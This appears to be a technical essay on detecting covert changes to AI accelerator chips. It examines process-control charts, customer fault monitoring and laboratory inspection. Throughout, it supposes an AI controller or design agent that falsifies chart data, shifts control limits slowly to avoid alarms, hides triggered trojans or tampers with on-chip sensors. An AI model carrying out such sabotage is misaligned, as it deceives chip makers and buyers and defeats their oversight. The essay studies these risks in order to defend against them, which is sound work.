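|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5σ | 155 | 38 |
| 1σ | 44 | 10 |
| 2σ | 6 | 4 |
| 3σ | 2 | 3 |

If the factory takes ten measurements a day, a Shewhart chart will signal a 1σ shift after about four days on average, and a CUSUM chart after about one. For a 0.5σ shift, the Shewhart chart takes about 16 days and the CUSUM chart about 4. For a 0.25σ shift, the Shewhart chart needs 281 measurements on average, not much less than the average of 370 between false alarms. Engineers can make the chart more sensitive by adding rules about runs and trends. SigmaXL's *Shewhart ARL* reports that using all eight common rules reduces the average time to signal a 1σ shift from 44 measurements to about 10, but also reduces the average time between false alarms from 370 measurements to 88.

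Yield analysis comes weeks later, when the wafers are finished. It detects large losses well, but chance variation can hide small ones. If a wafer holds 60 large chips and 60% of them normally work, the factory needs about 15 wafers to distinguish a five-point drop in yield from chance, using a threshold of three standard errors. A one-point drop takes about 360 wafers. Both numbers assume that the chips fail independently, but real yields also vary from lot to lot, so the factory would need more wafers. Our narrower wires still work on the day of the test, so the yield might not fall at all.

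The life test would probably not reveal them either. In a common model of electromigration, a wire's life is proportional to 1/J², where J is the current divided by the wire's cross-sectional area, so a wire 2% narrower fails about 4% sooner. Chips that would have survived the 1,000 hours comfortably still will. The maker will also normally have finished the test before the shift began, although some makers repeat it on later samples to monitor reliability.

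The same calculation shows that small shifts in wire width do little to shorten a wire's life. Halving that life would require making the wire about 29% narrower, a shift of more than 14σ, which a control chart would flag on the first measurement if its data had not been falsified. Some other failure mechanisms are more sensitive, so a small shift could do more damage through them. Even so, the controller could do much more harm if the chart's data were falsified.

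### The argument from yield

The sceptic's best argument about the factory is that yield affects profit, so foundry engineers study it every day and many customers follow it too. Changing a recipe to alter one property of a wafer tends to disturb others that somebody else measures. Foundries also run many matched machines side by side, and wafers from one that behaves differently will stand out. Most machine learning in factories covers single process steps or short sequences, according to SEMI, the association of chip-equipment suppliers. A controller that runs one etching step can't alter the electrical measurements made weeks later.

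This argument is strong for sudden or clumsy changes but weaker for a shift within normal variation, because machines drift anyway. Chamber walls collect residue, parts wear, and engineers expect the controller to make small corrections constantly. Jon Herlocker, whose company sells process-control software, says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Tackling Variability With AI-based Process Control* that such software can make these corrections autonomously. An engineer who reads the log of a normal week will therefore see many small changes, most of them sensible.

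A control chart's warning may not reach an engineer. According to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, automated factories often feed cumulative sum (CUSUM) totals into a loop that adjusts the process whenever the chart signals. This is useful when a machine has drifted, but if an AI controller running the loop caused the shift, the alarm goes to that same controller.

Control over the limits matters even more. Suppose the factory recalculates its chart every month from recent data, and the process moves 0.25σ in the same direction each month. At ten measurements a day, the Shewhart chart would signal about once a month, compared with 0.8 false alarms a month from a process that had not moved. After a year, the process would be 3σ from where it started. A chart that still used the original target would signal a 3σ shift within about two measurements.

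Specification limits might still expose the drift. They define which measurements are acceptable, while control limits describe how the process normally varies, and engineers don't usually change the specification limits when the control limits move. If the specification allowed 4.5σ on either side of the target, about one measurement in 15 would violate it after a 3σ drift. By then our wires would be 6% narrower and their lifetime about 12% shorter. A system that could change only the control limits would therefore have limited room to shift the process.

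Vendors and factories are looking at combining more of these functions. SEMI's programme on AI agents covers recipe optimisation, fault detection, AI-driven sampling and virtual metrology, in which a model estimates a measurement that no instrument has made. A framework described at SEMICON Taiwan, an industry conference, would detect abnormal signals, rank their likely causes, and recommend or carry out changes to sampling, process control and recipes. A system that did all of this could choose the setting, influence which wafers the factory measures, and offer the first explanation of an odd result. A slow shift could then look like ordinary drift without the system falsifying anything.

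A foundry could protect itself at modest cost by keeping the original targets and limits where the controller can't edit them. Engineers could also measure a few randomly chosen wafers each week on a tool that the controller doesn't schedule, and plot the results on a CUSUM chart against those targets. With ten such measurements a week, the chart would take about a week to detect a 1σ shift and about a month to detect a half-σ shift. It would still miss changes in any wafer property that the engineers didn't measure.

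## Customer acceptance tests and monitoring in service

Factories test each chip for only minutes, but the buyer will run it for years. Large buyers keep checking for faulty hardware during that time, because one bad accelerator can spoil a training run that uses thousands. Several have published their findings, nearly all of which concern silent data corruption, in which hardware returns a wrong result without signaling an error. These faults are accidental, but a covert change that corrupted results would at first look much the same to the customer. The findings therefore give a fair idea of which wrong results customers can and can't detect.

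### Testing before and after deployment

*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) describes how a cloud provider vets the machines it rents out for AI training. The parts pass tests at the manufacturer and again after assembly. Once a machine is in the data centre, the provider stresses its computing units and the links between its accelerators, then trains a small language model on it and compares the outputs with values computed in advance. The software fixes the order of every operation, so a healthy machine reproduces those values exactly and any difference points to corruption. The provider repeats the tests whenever a customer returns a machine. Some of the faulty machines in the study passed the tests at first and failed only after use in training.

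Some operators also rerun the factory's scan patterns on installed machines daily, weekly or monthly, according to Steve Pateras of Synopsys in Semiconductor Engineering's *Silent Data Errors Still Slipping Through The Cracks*. This can find chips that have weakened since leaving the factory, but it does little to detect a hardware trojan because the patterns come from the same netlist. Mitra and colleagues report a related problem at Google, where chip makers and data-centre operators sometimes use tests that are too similar.

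Acceptance tests find only a small share of defective machines. On one widely deployed Google server platform, a few days of testing after installation found 12% of the machines that Google eventually identified as defective. Later scheduled tests found 29%. The rest were found when something went wrong in real use, 49% through crashes and other suspicious events and 10% through checks that engineers had built into important services.

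One reason is that many faulty chips rarely make mistakes. In Google's tests of CPUs (general-purpose processors) already known to corrupt data, the median chip produced about one wrong output every 51 days of checking. For defective AI accelerators, the median was about one every 45 days. If errors occur at random, a three-day test would have about a 6% chance of catching the median CPU.

### Meta's three methods

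Meta reports about one silent-corruption fault per thousand devices, whereas bit flips caused by radiation had fallen to about one per million. Google's estimate is similar, at about 1,000 per million chips, although its individual platforms range from 318 to 1,857 per million. Meta's figure also fits its earlier results. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and Beadon, 2021) reports that the company found hundreds of faulty CPUs after testing hundreds of thousands of machines.

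Meta looks for these devices with three systems. Fleetscanner runs targeted tests while a machine is out of service for maintenance, such as a firmware upgrade, and covers the whole fleet every 45 to 60 days. Ripple runs tests alongside live work, each lasting milliseconds to seconds, so it covers the fleet in days. Hardware Sentinel runs no tests and instead looks for processor cores on which ordinary applications raise an unusual number of exceptions. Meta says that Hardware Sentinel outperforms its testing-based methods by 41%, but doesn't say exactly what the percentage measures.

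Some faults take much longer to find than others. Smolaks reports in *Engineers at Meta Reveal How They Mitigate Hidden CPU Defects at Scale* that one of Meta's methods could find 70% of the corruptions within 15 days. Only opportunistic tests, which each machine underwent about every six months at the time, could find the rest.

Google has a rule similar to Hardware Sentinel for crashes in the operating system's kernel, the central program that controls the machine. Engineers might suspect a core if, within 30 days, at least 80% of a machine's kernel crashes occur on it, with five or more crashes in at least three different functions. Over 70% of the cores flagged this way corrupted data, and fewer than 10% were false alarms. The rule ignores repeated crashes in the same function because a software bug is the more likely cause.

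### ByteDance's defective GPUs

The most detailed evidence about AI training comes from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) presented *SDCs in the Wild* in July at OSDI, a conference on operating systems. The paper examines 23 defective GPUs (graphics processing units, the most widely used AI accelerators) from the clusters where ByteDance trains language models. Ten had failed offline stress tests that used real training workloads. The other 13 had disrupted live training by crashing the job or making the model misbehave, for example with a sudden jump in its loss (the measure of its error).

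These failures are easy to mistake for software bugs. In one case, a GPU miscalculated a position in a table, and the program crashed several steps later in code that was correct. In another, engineers restarted training ten times from the same saved state. The loss jumped in at least six of the runs, at different steps, while at least two ran normally. This inconsistency eventually led them to suspect the hardware. Engineers often spend days or weeks looking for a software bug before they suspect a hardware fault.

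The standard hardware indicators (memory-error counts, clock speeds, temperatures, performance counters and status registers) all looked the same on defective GPUs as on healthy ones. Some faults also affected only certain calculations. One GPU made errors in 32-bit arithmetic but computed correctly in the five other number formats tested. Another failed only for inputs within certain ranges, and its answers were off by less than 0.001 on average.

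Results that are obviously invalid are also rare. Tung, Huang and colleagues simulated permanent faults in one of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs for *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026). Only about 1% of the silent corruptions produced infinity or "not a number", the values a program can most easily recognise as wrong.

Zheng and colleagues compared several ways of finding the defective GPUs in ByteDance's production clusters.

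| Method | Defective GPUs found |
|---|---|
| Hardware diagnostic tools | 30% |
| GPU-Burn, a general stress test | 20% |
| Stress test with inputs chosen to expose errors | 37.5% |
| Watching the loss and the size of training updates | 25% |
| Checking training values against calculated bounds | 50% |
| Hardware Sentinel, applied to GPUs | 17.5% |
| Replaying the original workload | 100% |

All three offline tests missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs. Hardware Sentinel's low score doesn't contradict Meta's claim, because abnormal behaviour appeared in the GPU logs too late for the method to help. Replay's perfect score may overstate how well it works, because the comparison includes only GPUs that ByteDance had confirmed as defective and would leave out a faulty GPU that nobody had suspected. When the team injected artificial errors into training, replay found 91% of them.

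Replay requires repeatable training. ByteDance fixes the random-number sequences, the computing routines and the order of messages between machines, which changes the time per training step by less than 0.01%. After an anomaly, its tool SDCHunter returns to the last saved state, splits the cluster in half and gives both halves the same data. Healthy halves produce identical numbers, so comparing hashes taken at the boundaries between model stages shows which group of machines differs. If it is unclear which half is wrong, spare machines run a third copy.

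The job drops the suspect group and resumes within an hour. A slower replay then compares the suspect group's intermediate results with those of healthy machines until it finds the first wrong value, which identifies the defective GPU. The replay takes less than an hour, whereas finding a defective GPU used to take days. SDCHunter had resolved 40 incidents by the time Zheng and colleagues submitted the paper.

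The team also measured how often a defective GPU repeats its error when it replays the workload that raised the alarm. Some GPUs failed every time, but the rarest error appeared in only one in 100 million replays, so Zheng and colleagues say that a stress test of fixed length is not a reliable basis for accepting a GPU. Recording a GPU's intermediate results in detail doesn't always help expose errors either. Two of the GPUs made fewer errors while being recorded, probably because the recording changed the timing of the work.

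Ma and colleagues also found that errors depended on the workload. They trained a language model on 15 machines that had failed the cloud provider's tests, and three of the machines made no errors.

### Ageing or faults present from the start

ByteDance found 25% of its confirmed cases in testing before deployment, 25% in the first two months of service, 10% within six months and 40% about a year after deployment. Zheng and colleagues attribute the cases to ageing rather than manufacturing defects. The error rate typically rose once a GPU had started to fail, and the vendor's analysis suggested that sustained heavy computation had gradually changed the electrical resistance in the arithmetic circuits.

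Others in the industry disagree. Semiconductor Engineering reports a belief that about 80% of silent corruptions come from test escapes, chips that were already faulty when they left the factory but passed testing. Mitra and colleagues also attribute Google's cases to manufacturing defects, some of which worsen early in service, and do not expect end-of-life ageing to be the cause.

The ByteDance dates show when somebody noticed a fault, which may be long after it first appeared. A GPU could be defective from the first day and cause no trouble until a new model used the faulty circuit with values that triggered the fault. A rising error rate is harder to explain that way, though, and GPUs that train models at full load for months are under more stress than many server CPUs. The 80% figure isn't strong evidence either, since the article gives no source for it and mostly quotes companies that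 sell test tools. Both explanations probably account for some cases, but a few dozen GPUs at one company aren't enough to establish the proportions.

The dispute matters if a covert change makes chips wear out early. A large operator would notice the effect. If 0.5% of a fleet of 100,000 chips normally failed each year, there would be about 500 failures, give or take roughly 22 by chance, so a doubling would be unmistakable. But the operator could attribute the extra failures to normal wear, because engineers expect heavily used accelerators to age.

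On-chip monitors could give an earlier warning. Evelyn Landman of proteanTecs, which sells such monitors, told Semiconductor Engineering that they can show after three years whether a server chip has aged as expected. The estimate of expected aging would need to come from a source other than the AI suspected of altering the design.

### Running each instruction twice

CPU tests normally check a result by reversing the calculation (for example, decrypting what they have just encrypted), comparing the answers from different cores, or comparing the answer with a stored one from hardware believed to be healthy. Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues at Stanford University and Google improved on these tests in *ITHICA* (2026). They take an ordinary program, add a second copy of many of its instructions and compare the results of the two copies.

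A defective circuit may not make the same mistake in both copies, because the processor's internal state changes between them and many defects cause errors only in certain states. In 24% of the errors that the team detected on its closely studied servers, both copies were wrong but gave different answers.

The team tested more than 3,000 servers that Google had withdrawn from use as suspected of being defective. The new checks found 89 defective servers, 39% more than the 64 found by the checks already built into the same test programs. The team then added its checks to ordinary data-centre programs, which have no final answer to compare, and found another 11.

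Short tests did badly here too. Of 14 faulty servers that the team studied closely, only one repeated its error when it ran the failing instruction alone, and one more when it ran a short block of instructions. The rest needed much longer programs, which fits ByteDance's experience with replay. The servers were 6 to 81 months old, which Vavelidou and colleagues take as evidence that ageing is not the only cause.

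The results cover only CPUs. The servers were already suspected of being defective, so the study can't show how many defective servers remain in service unnoticed.

### When every chip has the same change

The customers' record partly supports the sceptic. Customers find errors that depend on rare combinations of data and circumstances, even when the chip has passed the factory's tests and its sensor readings look normal. They also test or monitor every machine they own, so they don't have the sampling problem of a laboratory that can open only a few chips. A selective change that corrupted results in one chip in a thousand would resemble the defects that Google, Meta and ByteDance already catch, and these companies would probably catch many of the altered chips in the same way.

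Comparing chips with each other works because a defect normally affects only one unit. If every chip has the same change and its effect depends only on the input, all of them make the same error, and comparing them won't reveal the error, however large it is.

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They write that a majority vote can't resolve the problem if every copy of the job is wrong in the same way, and that ByteDance would then turn to machines known to be good and to the vendor's diagnostics. They consider this unlikely because GPUs break down independently. That is reasonable for defects, but a change shared by every GPU of a design would also be in the ones believed to be good. Stored answers computed on an earlier chip of that design have the same weakness.

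A factory could also make a selective change to every chip in one customer's order. That customer's machines would then all produce the same results, so comparing them with each other would not reveal the change. Two companies that had bought the same model could check for this with little effort by running the same repeatable program and exchanging hashes of the results. They would need identical software and settings, and the check would still miss a change made to both companies' chips.

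Normal fault-finding could steer engineers away from a change common to all the chips. Google's crash rule flags crashes concentrated on one core and ignores repeated crashes in the same function, but a common change might produce repeated crashes in the same function across the fleet. Under ByteDance's method, an error that returned at the same step on every set of machines would look like a bug in the training code. Engineers would start with the software, and they might eventually rule out every other cause and identify the chip, as Thomas Nicely did with the Pentium's division bug. However, a small error in a training run might never prompt an investigation.

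Running each instruction twice could catch some changes shared by all the chips, because it compares a chip with itself and doesn't need an unaltered chip for comparison. It would catch a change that affected only one of the two runs, for example because the trigger depended on what the processor had just been doing. It would miss a change that depended only on the numbers being multiplied, since that would affect both runs. The technique developed partly from methods for finding design bugs in new chips.

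### References from outside the design

If a customer's chips all share a change that makes them give the same wrong answers, the customer needs a reference without that change to expose it. The obvious candidates are another maker's chip, or an older chip from the same maker if engineers finished its design before the suspected system took part. Many large operators already own more than one kind of accelerator.

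Healthy chips of different designs don't give identical results. Computers round the result of each floating-point addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and different designs add in different orders. Even among identical GPUs, Zheng and colleagues found that moving a training job from 64 healthy GPUs to 128 changed the loss by more than a defective GPU did. Comparing whole training runs on chips from different makers would therefore reveal only large errors. A customer could compare single operations within a small tolerance, but would miss any corruption smaller than that tolerance.

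Testers can avoid the rounding problem by choosing inputs carefully. Suppose two matrices contain only whole numbers between −8 and 8, and each value in their product is a sum of 4,096 terms. No running total can exceed 4,096 × 64 = 262,144, which 32-bit floating point represents exactly. If both chips add and report the results in that format, they must agree to the last bit, whatever order they add the terms in. Such a test could expose a general fault in the multiplier, but it would miss a change that responds only to numbers outside that range.

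Engineers could also write a software model that reproduces the chip's arithmetic bit by bit and run it on ordinary processors. The model handles rounding properly and works for any input, but it is slow. If an accelerator performs 10^15 operations a second and the model manages 10^9, checking one second of work takes more than 11 days, so a customer could check only a tiny random sample. As with any reference, the model's writers should work from the specification, not the RTL.

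Mathematical checks cost much less. Suppose the chip has multiplied matrices A and B and returned C. The customer picks a vector w, which is a simple list of numbers, and tests whether

C w = A (B w).

For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the full multiplication takes about 137 billion operations, while the test takes about 100 million. The customer could run the test on another maker's processor, so that the suspect chip isn't used to check its own output.

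If w is a fixed list of ones, errors of +1 and −1 in the same row of C cancel and the test misses them. Choosing each entry of w at random, as 0 or 1, prevents anyone from arranging in advance for errors to cancel. If C contains a wrong value, switching the matching entry of w between 0 and 1 changes the result of the test, so at least one of the two choices reveals the error. One random vector misses a wrong answer at most half the time, and ten independent vectors miss it less than once in a thousand.

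That guarantee assumes exact arithmetic. With floating-point numbers, the test has to allow for rounding, so it can mistake small errors for rounding. When Ma and colleagues tried the version with a list of ones on their faulty machines, it raised frequent alarms on one machine and few or none on the others. They ran this experiment in 32-bit arithmetic because the theory behind the check doesn't hold for the 16-bit format they used elsewhere in the study, and the machines may not have made the same errors in both formats. Even so, the result suggests that a check that takes little compute can miss many real corruptions.

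### Changes that leave the results correct

All these methods check for wrong answers, so they would miss a chip that leaked data or had a weakened safeguard but still calculated correctly. Its outputs would match those of other chips of the same model, another maker's chip and a perfect software model. To find a weakened safeguard, testers would have to attack it directly, as with the processor flaws described earlier.

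Telemetry might reveal a leak that noticeably changed the chip's power use or speed. But ByteDance's defective GPUs gave normal readings, which shows that telemetry may reveal little. The chip also takes many of these readings itself, using circuits and firmware that an AI agent might have helped to design. Power meters in the rack and network traffic records are more independent, but neither would easily detect a tiny circuit or a small amount of data hidden in normal traffic.

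A correctness test can't detect a triggered change until the trigger fires. Years of service give the trigger more chances to fire than any factory test could, and a timer set for a month after installation would go off in the data centre. But a trigger that depends on a signal known only to its maker might never fire by accident. The rare errors at ByteDance don't show that customers would find such a trigger, because in 13 of the 23 cases the GPU's errors had already disrupted training before anyone looked for a cause.

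Once the trigger fires, the chance of detection depends on how many results the payload corrupts. If a customer checks a random 1% of its results against a sound reference, the same reasoning as in the earlier sampling formula shows that the payload must corrupt about 230 results before the customer has a 90% chance of checking one of them. A payload that corrupts only one result has a 99% chance of escaping this check. If the payload instead shuts the chip down, the operator will see what looks like an ordinary hardware failure.

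A change could also affect only speed. Fleetscanner has found hundreds of machines whose performance differs from the rest, so it might catch a selective change that slowed some chips. But if every chip of the design were 2% slower than it should be, Fleetscanner would detect nothing unusual. The buyer could compare the chip's speed with what its maker promised, but an agent that helped design the chip may also have helped estimate that speed.

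## Independent laboratory inspection of finished chips

Ordinary qualification doesn't include a search for tampering, so a buyer or government that wants one has to arrange it separately. A laboratory can look for an added circuit without waiting for it to cause an error, so inspection suits changes that stay dormant until a rare trigger. The methods range from electrical measurements that leave the chip usable to teardowns that destroy it.

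### Electrical fingerprints

The least invasive method is to run a fixed program on the chip and record how much power it draws, how long signals take along chosen paths, or what electromagnetic field it gives off. Researchers call this recording a fingerprint. Added circuitry can draw current or slow the signal on a wire even while dormant, so an altered chip should have a slightly different fingerprint from a clean one.

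Clean chips also differ from each other, because no factory can make billions of transistors exactly alike. Repeating a measurement averages out the instrument's noise but leaves the difference between chips. Suppose an addition raises power consumption by δ, and clean chips vary with a standard deviation of σ. If a laboratory measures n altered chips and n clean ones, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is σ√(2/n). For δ to equal three standard errors, each group must contain

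n = 18 (σ/δ)²

chips. With invented figures of 5% for σ and 0.01% for δ, n is 4.5 million. If the laboratory can measure one hundredth of the chip at a time, the same addition accounts for about 1% of the power in its own region, and n falls to 450, provided that the regions also vary by 5%. Even that is generous, because it assumes that somebody has already sorted the altered chips from the clean ones.

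Sisejkovic and colleagues similarly conclude that fingerprinting works to some degree, but that a laboratory would need a fingerprint for every part of the chip and that manufacturing variation makes small abnormalities infeasible to detect. Most of these methods also need a chip known to be clean.

Testers can cancel some of the variation. If one chip is 3% faster than average throughout, they can divide each of its delays by that chip's average delay and compare the ratios. This doesn't remove random differences between neighbouring transistors.

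Designers can also build sensors into the chip, such as ring oscillators, which are loops of logic gates whose switching speed depends on the local supply voltage. If an added circuit nearby draws current, the voltage drops slightly and the loop slows down. *Mitigating Hardware Trojan Risks in the Global IC Supply Chain*, a thesis from the University of Waterloo, describes a network of these sensors on a 28-nanometre process. The network separated every clean device from every altered one, although only for one benchmark trojan. The thesis also describes measuring the chip's power use from outside while feeding in random inputs. The measurements clearly showed when a trojan became active, but random inputs were an impractical way to find its trigger.

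However, Ashok and colleagues warn that an attacker can modify built-in sensors to cancel out the protection, and an AI agent that helped to design the chip could do the same.

A laboratory can compare chips with one another without knowing which ones are clean, but *Trojan Awakener* (Krachenfels, Seifert and Tajik, 2021) points out that at least one of them must be clean. If every chip had the same change, the laboratory would have to compare them with a simulated fingerprint, and a 1% error in the simulation would hide most additions.

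### Imaging a powered chip

Ashok and colleagues' diamond sensor measures many places at once. The diamond contains tiny defects that glow red under green light, and their response to microwaves depends on the local magnetic field. Current in the chip's power wiring creates a magnetic field, so a camera pointed at the diamond can record where current is flowing. One image covers a square about 4 millimetres across, with pixels of about 6 micrometres, and takes one to five minutes. A conventional electromagnetic probe measures one point at a time, with a resolution of about 60 micrometres.

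At that rate, imaging a large accelerator chip of 800 square millimetres would take roughly one to four hours. But the team had opened the package to put the diamond close to the wiring. Accelerators are usually mounted with the wiring facing the package, so the sensor would have to measure through the silicon, which would blur the image unless a technician thinned the silicon first. A sharper image also wouldn't remove the manufacturing variation. The smallest triggers the method detected were far larger than a trojan needs to be.

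Silicon is transparent to near-infrared light, so a camera can also photograph the circuitry through the back of the chip. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) proposes doing this while the chip is on its circuit board. Ordinary front-side microscopy would require removing the chip, because its circuitry faces the board. Near-infrared light has a wavelength of around a micrometre, so it can show how the large blocks are arranged but can't separate the individual transistors of a modern chip. The images might reveal a substituted chip or a large extra block.

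Krachenfels and colleagues get more detail by using a laser to read which transistors are on. They stop the chip's clock and make its supply voltage rise and fall slightly at a known frequency. The density of charge carriers in each transistor then varies at the same frequency, by an amount that depends on whether the transistor is on or off. These variations change how strongly the silicon reflects the laser. The researchers scan the laser across the back of the chip and record only the reflections that vary at that frequency, which gives them a map of the chip's logic states.

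The team tested the method on FPGAs made on 28- and 20-nanometre processes. They recorded a snapshot of a clean configuration, then another after altering the configuration. Comparing the snapshots revealed changes as small as a single logic gate, even when the trojan was dormant.

This result is far more sensitive than any from fingerprinting, but the team began with a configuration they knew to be clean. A buyer of custom chips from a suspected factory has no such clean reference, but could try to predict the map from the netlist and layout if those files are trustworthy. Both chips must also stop in the same clock cycle, or ordinary differences in their data will look like tampering. The transistors on a 3-nanometre accelerator are much smaller than those on the FPGAs, and some of the newest processes put power wiring on the back of the chip, where it blocks the light.

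### Taking the chip apart

A laboratory normally has to destroy a chip to see every transistor and wire. Technicians take the chip out of its package, grind or etch away one layer at a time, and photograph each layer with a scanning electron microscope. Software joins the images into a picture of the whole layer and compares it with the layout. An extra transistor or a rerouted wire should show up as a difference.

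The main difficulty is that the chip is very large compared with its features. A microscope that records 20 million pixels a second, each 5 nanometres wide, would take about 19 days to scan the 32 trillion pixels in one layer of an 800-square-millimetre chip. The upper layers have wider wires and need fewer pixels, and a laboratory can run several microscopes, but a full teardown of a large accelerator would still take months.

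A laboratory that only wants to check the transistors can remove the silicon from the back of the chip and photograph the lowest layer once, which avoids slowly removing one layer after another. *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, the 2023 study mentioned earlier, did this with four chips, made on 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometre processes. This method would miss a change made only in the upper wiring.

The sceptic has a strong case when a factory makes a change to every chip after sign-off, because inspectors need only one chip and the designers still have a layout from before the change to compare it with. The remaining question is whether the images always show the difference.

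### Cells that look alike

The 2023 team published its images with anonymised layouts, and Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues reanalysed them in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* in March 2026. Designers assemble most digital circuits from standard cells, ready-made blocks of a few transistors that each perform a simple function. The 2023 team had replaced some cells in the layouts with others, so that a few cells in the manufactured chips differed from those in the reference layouts. The team's method found all the replacements on the three older processes but missed three of the six at 28 nanometres. The 2023 images weren't enough to determine whether the images or the cells themselves caused the misses.

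Dorschel and colleagues concentrated on vias, the vertical metal connections that appear as bright dots in the images. For each type of cell, their software lines up images of 50 copies from around the chip and keeps only the dots that appear in most of them. This removes random flaws and leaves a template. The software then compares every cell on the chip with the template for the cell type specified in the layout, and flags the cell if a different template fits better.

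The similarity between two templates is the share of their dots that line up. If two cells have 16 dots between them and 12 line up, the score is 0.75. A score of 1 means every dot matches, so the software can't tell the cells apart.

| Process | Replacements planted | Missed in 2023 | Missed in 2026 | False alarms in 2023 | False alarms in 2026 | Different cells with a score of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
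| 90 nm | 6 | 0 | 0 | 136 | 30 | 1 pair |
| 65 nm | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | Over 5,000 | None |
| 40 nm | 6 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 16 | 1 pair |
| 28 nm | 6 | 3 | 0 | 343 | 91 | 5 pairs |

The new method detected all 24 planted replacements. It produced thousands of false alarms on the 65-nanometre chip because the software misidentified bright specks in the images as vias. The paper reports fewer false alarms on three of the four chips, but its table shows a reduction on only two.

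None of the planted replacements happened to use a pair of cells that looked identical, so the perfect detection score doesn't show whether the method would catch such swaps. To test more carefully chosen replacements, Dorschel and colleagues compared every copy of the most similar cells with the template for its look-alike. At 28 nanometres, the method missed a very high share of the swaps for the five identical-looking pairs, but did much better from the sixth most similar pair onwards.

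A sharper microscope might not help much, because the vias in these pairs are in the same places. Photographing the lowest metal layer instead would separate some similar cells, but Dorschel and colleagues expect little or no visible difference there in the hardest cases. They also found that cells resembled each other more at 28 nanometres than on the older processes, with an average score of 0.5 compared with 0.35 to 0.37. They predict that smaller processes will be worse, which is plausible because smaller cells have to follow a more regular pattern, but they are extrapolating from a single 28-nanometre library.

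The study's findings also all come from one set of images, so two cells that looked alike there might look different under better conditions. The team didn't test whether electrical measurements would reveal a swap. They assumed that the attacker only swapped cells for others from the same library. They also assumed that the design was trustworthy when it left the designers, so the study doesn't cover covert steering by a design agent.

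Designers can prevent this by keeping the look-alike cells out of sensitive designs. A factory could still substitute one of them, but the substitute would no longer resemble any cell in the design, so the comparison would expose it. Banning the nine types involved at 28 nanometres increased the area of a small processor design by 0.013% and its power consumption by 0.022%, with a similarly small effect on timing. The effects may be larger in other designs. If an AI agent runs the synthesis software, someone should also check that it obeyed the ban, using a short script that lists the cells in the netlist.

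The analysis took modest effort. On a laptop, finding the vias in the 28-nanometre images took about 20 hours and the remaining computation about three and a half. Manual review took another two to four hours. Analysing an accelerator would take much more work. If it had a thousand times as many cells and the software raised false alarms at the same rate, there would be 91,000 false alarms instead of 91. Analysts could start with the most suspicious ones, but they would have to decide how many to check.

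### Changes in doping

Factories add small amounts of other elements to silicon to control how it conducts electricity, a process called doping. A change in doping can alter what a transistor does without changing the shape of the transistor or its wires. Researchers described hardware trojans that work this way in 2013. Optical inspection and the usual comparison with a layout can miss them because both check only shapes. This seems a serious objection to physical inspection, because even a complete and perfectly sharp set of ordinary images might not reveal the change.

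A year later, another team showed how to make differences in doping visible with an electron microscope. Dorschel and colleagues accept that this could distinguish some of the cells that look identical in ordinary images, but they expect uniformly good images of a whole chip to be expensive and difficult to obtain. A laboratory could more easily examine a few sensitive areas, such as the circuits that protect memory, if the designers told it where to look.

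Doping changes are detectable, but an inspector who doesn't look for them specifically may well miss them. Laser imaging might also help, because it responds to charge carriers and not to shapes, but Krachenfels and colleagues demonstrated it on reconfigured FPGAs, not on chips with altered doping. The factory's own records could also reveal doping changes. A factory would normally have to alter a mask to change the doping of only certain transistors, and an honest comparison of that mask with its original data should reveal the difference.

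### X-rays

X-ray imaging could in principle check a chip's structure without destroying it. A computer combines views from many angles into a three-dimensional picture, as a hospital CT scanner does. The best results come from synchrotrons, particle accelerators that produce very bright X-rays. These scans use ptychography, a lensless technique in which a computer reconstructs the image from how the X-rays scatter at many overlapping positions on the chip.

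The resolution of X-ray imaging has improved quickly. *SLS-2*, a paper on the upgrade of the Swiss Light Source synchrotron, cites a 2017 scan of an Intel chip at 15-nanometre resolution, covering a region 10 micrometres across. The same synchrotron has since reached 4 nanometres, according to the Swiss government's *New X-ray world record*. Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* mentions security inspection as a reason for wanting such images. Researchers have also used X-rays to examine AMD processors made on TSMC's 7-nanometre process, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers detail revolutionary new X-ray tech for seeing inside computer chips*.

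Coverage has improved much less. *Attentional Ptycho-Tomography (APT) for three-dimensional nanoscale X-ray imaging with minimal data acquisition* (2022) describes a 12.5-hour scan at Argonne National Laboratory of a roughly 25-by-93-micrometre piece of a 16-nanometre chip. The main reconstruction step took another 362 hours on eight GPUs of a model that is now old, and the paper's aim was to shorten both stages. In *High-speed X-ray ptychographic tomography* (2022), Batey, Rau and Cipiccia describe scanning a cube 20 micrometres wide in less than three hours at Diamond Light Source.

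Few companies can use a synchrotron whenever they like, so some researchers are developing smaller equipment. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (Fonseca, Levine and colleagues, 2026) describes an X-ray scanner built inside an electron microscope at NIST. The scanner imaged about 1,200 cubic micrometres of a 130-nanometre chip in just over 10 hours, with a resolution of 75 to 80 nanometres. The same scan had taken about 240 hours with its previous detector. The image quality suggests that two hours would have been enough with the new one.

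The last column of the table shows how long each scan would take at the same speed for the whole of an 800-square-millimetre chip.

| Scan | Area of circuit | Time | Time for a large chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argonne synchrotron | 2,340 square micrometres | 12.5 hours | About 490 years |
| Diamond Light Source | 400 square micrometres | Under 3 hours | Up to 680 years |
| NIST laboratory scanner | About 360 square micrometres | 10 hours | About 2,500 years |

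These figures exclude the time for reconstruction. The scans had different resolutions, and none was meant to cover a whole chip. Taking flat images is much faster. Batey and colleagues imaged up to 273 square micrometres a second, which would cover the large chip in about 34 days. But a flat image shows all the layers on top of each other, so individual wires would be hard to follow.

These methods also require damaging the chip. According to Tom's Hardware, X-ray images of this kind reach up to 5 micrometres deep, whereas a finished chip is usually hundreds of micrometres thick. Fonseca and colleagues thinned their sample until only six circuit layers and a few micrometres of silicon remained. The scan itself didn't damage the sample, but the chip could not have gone back into service after the thinning.

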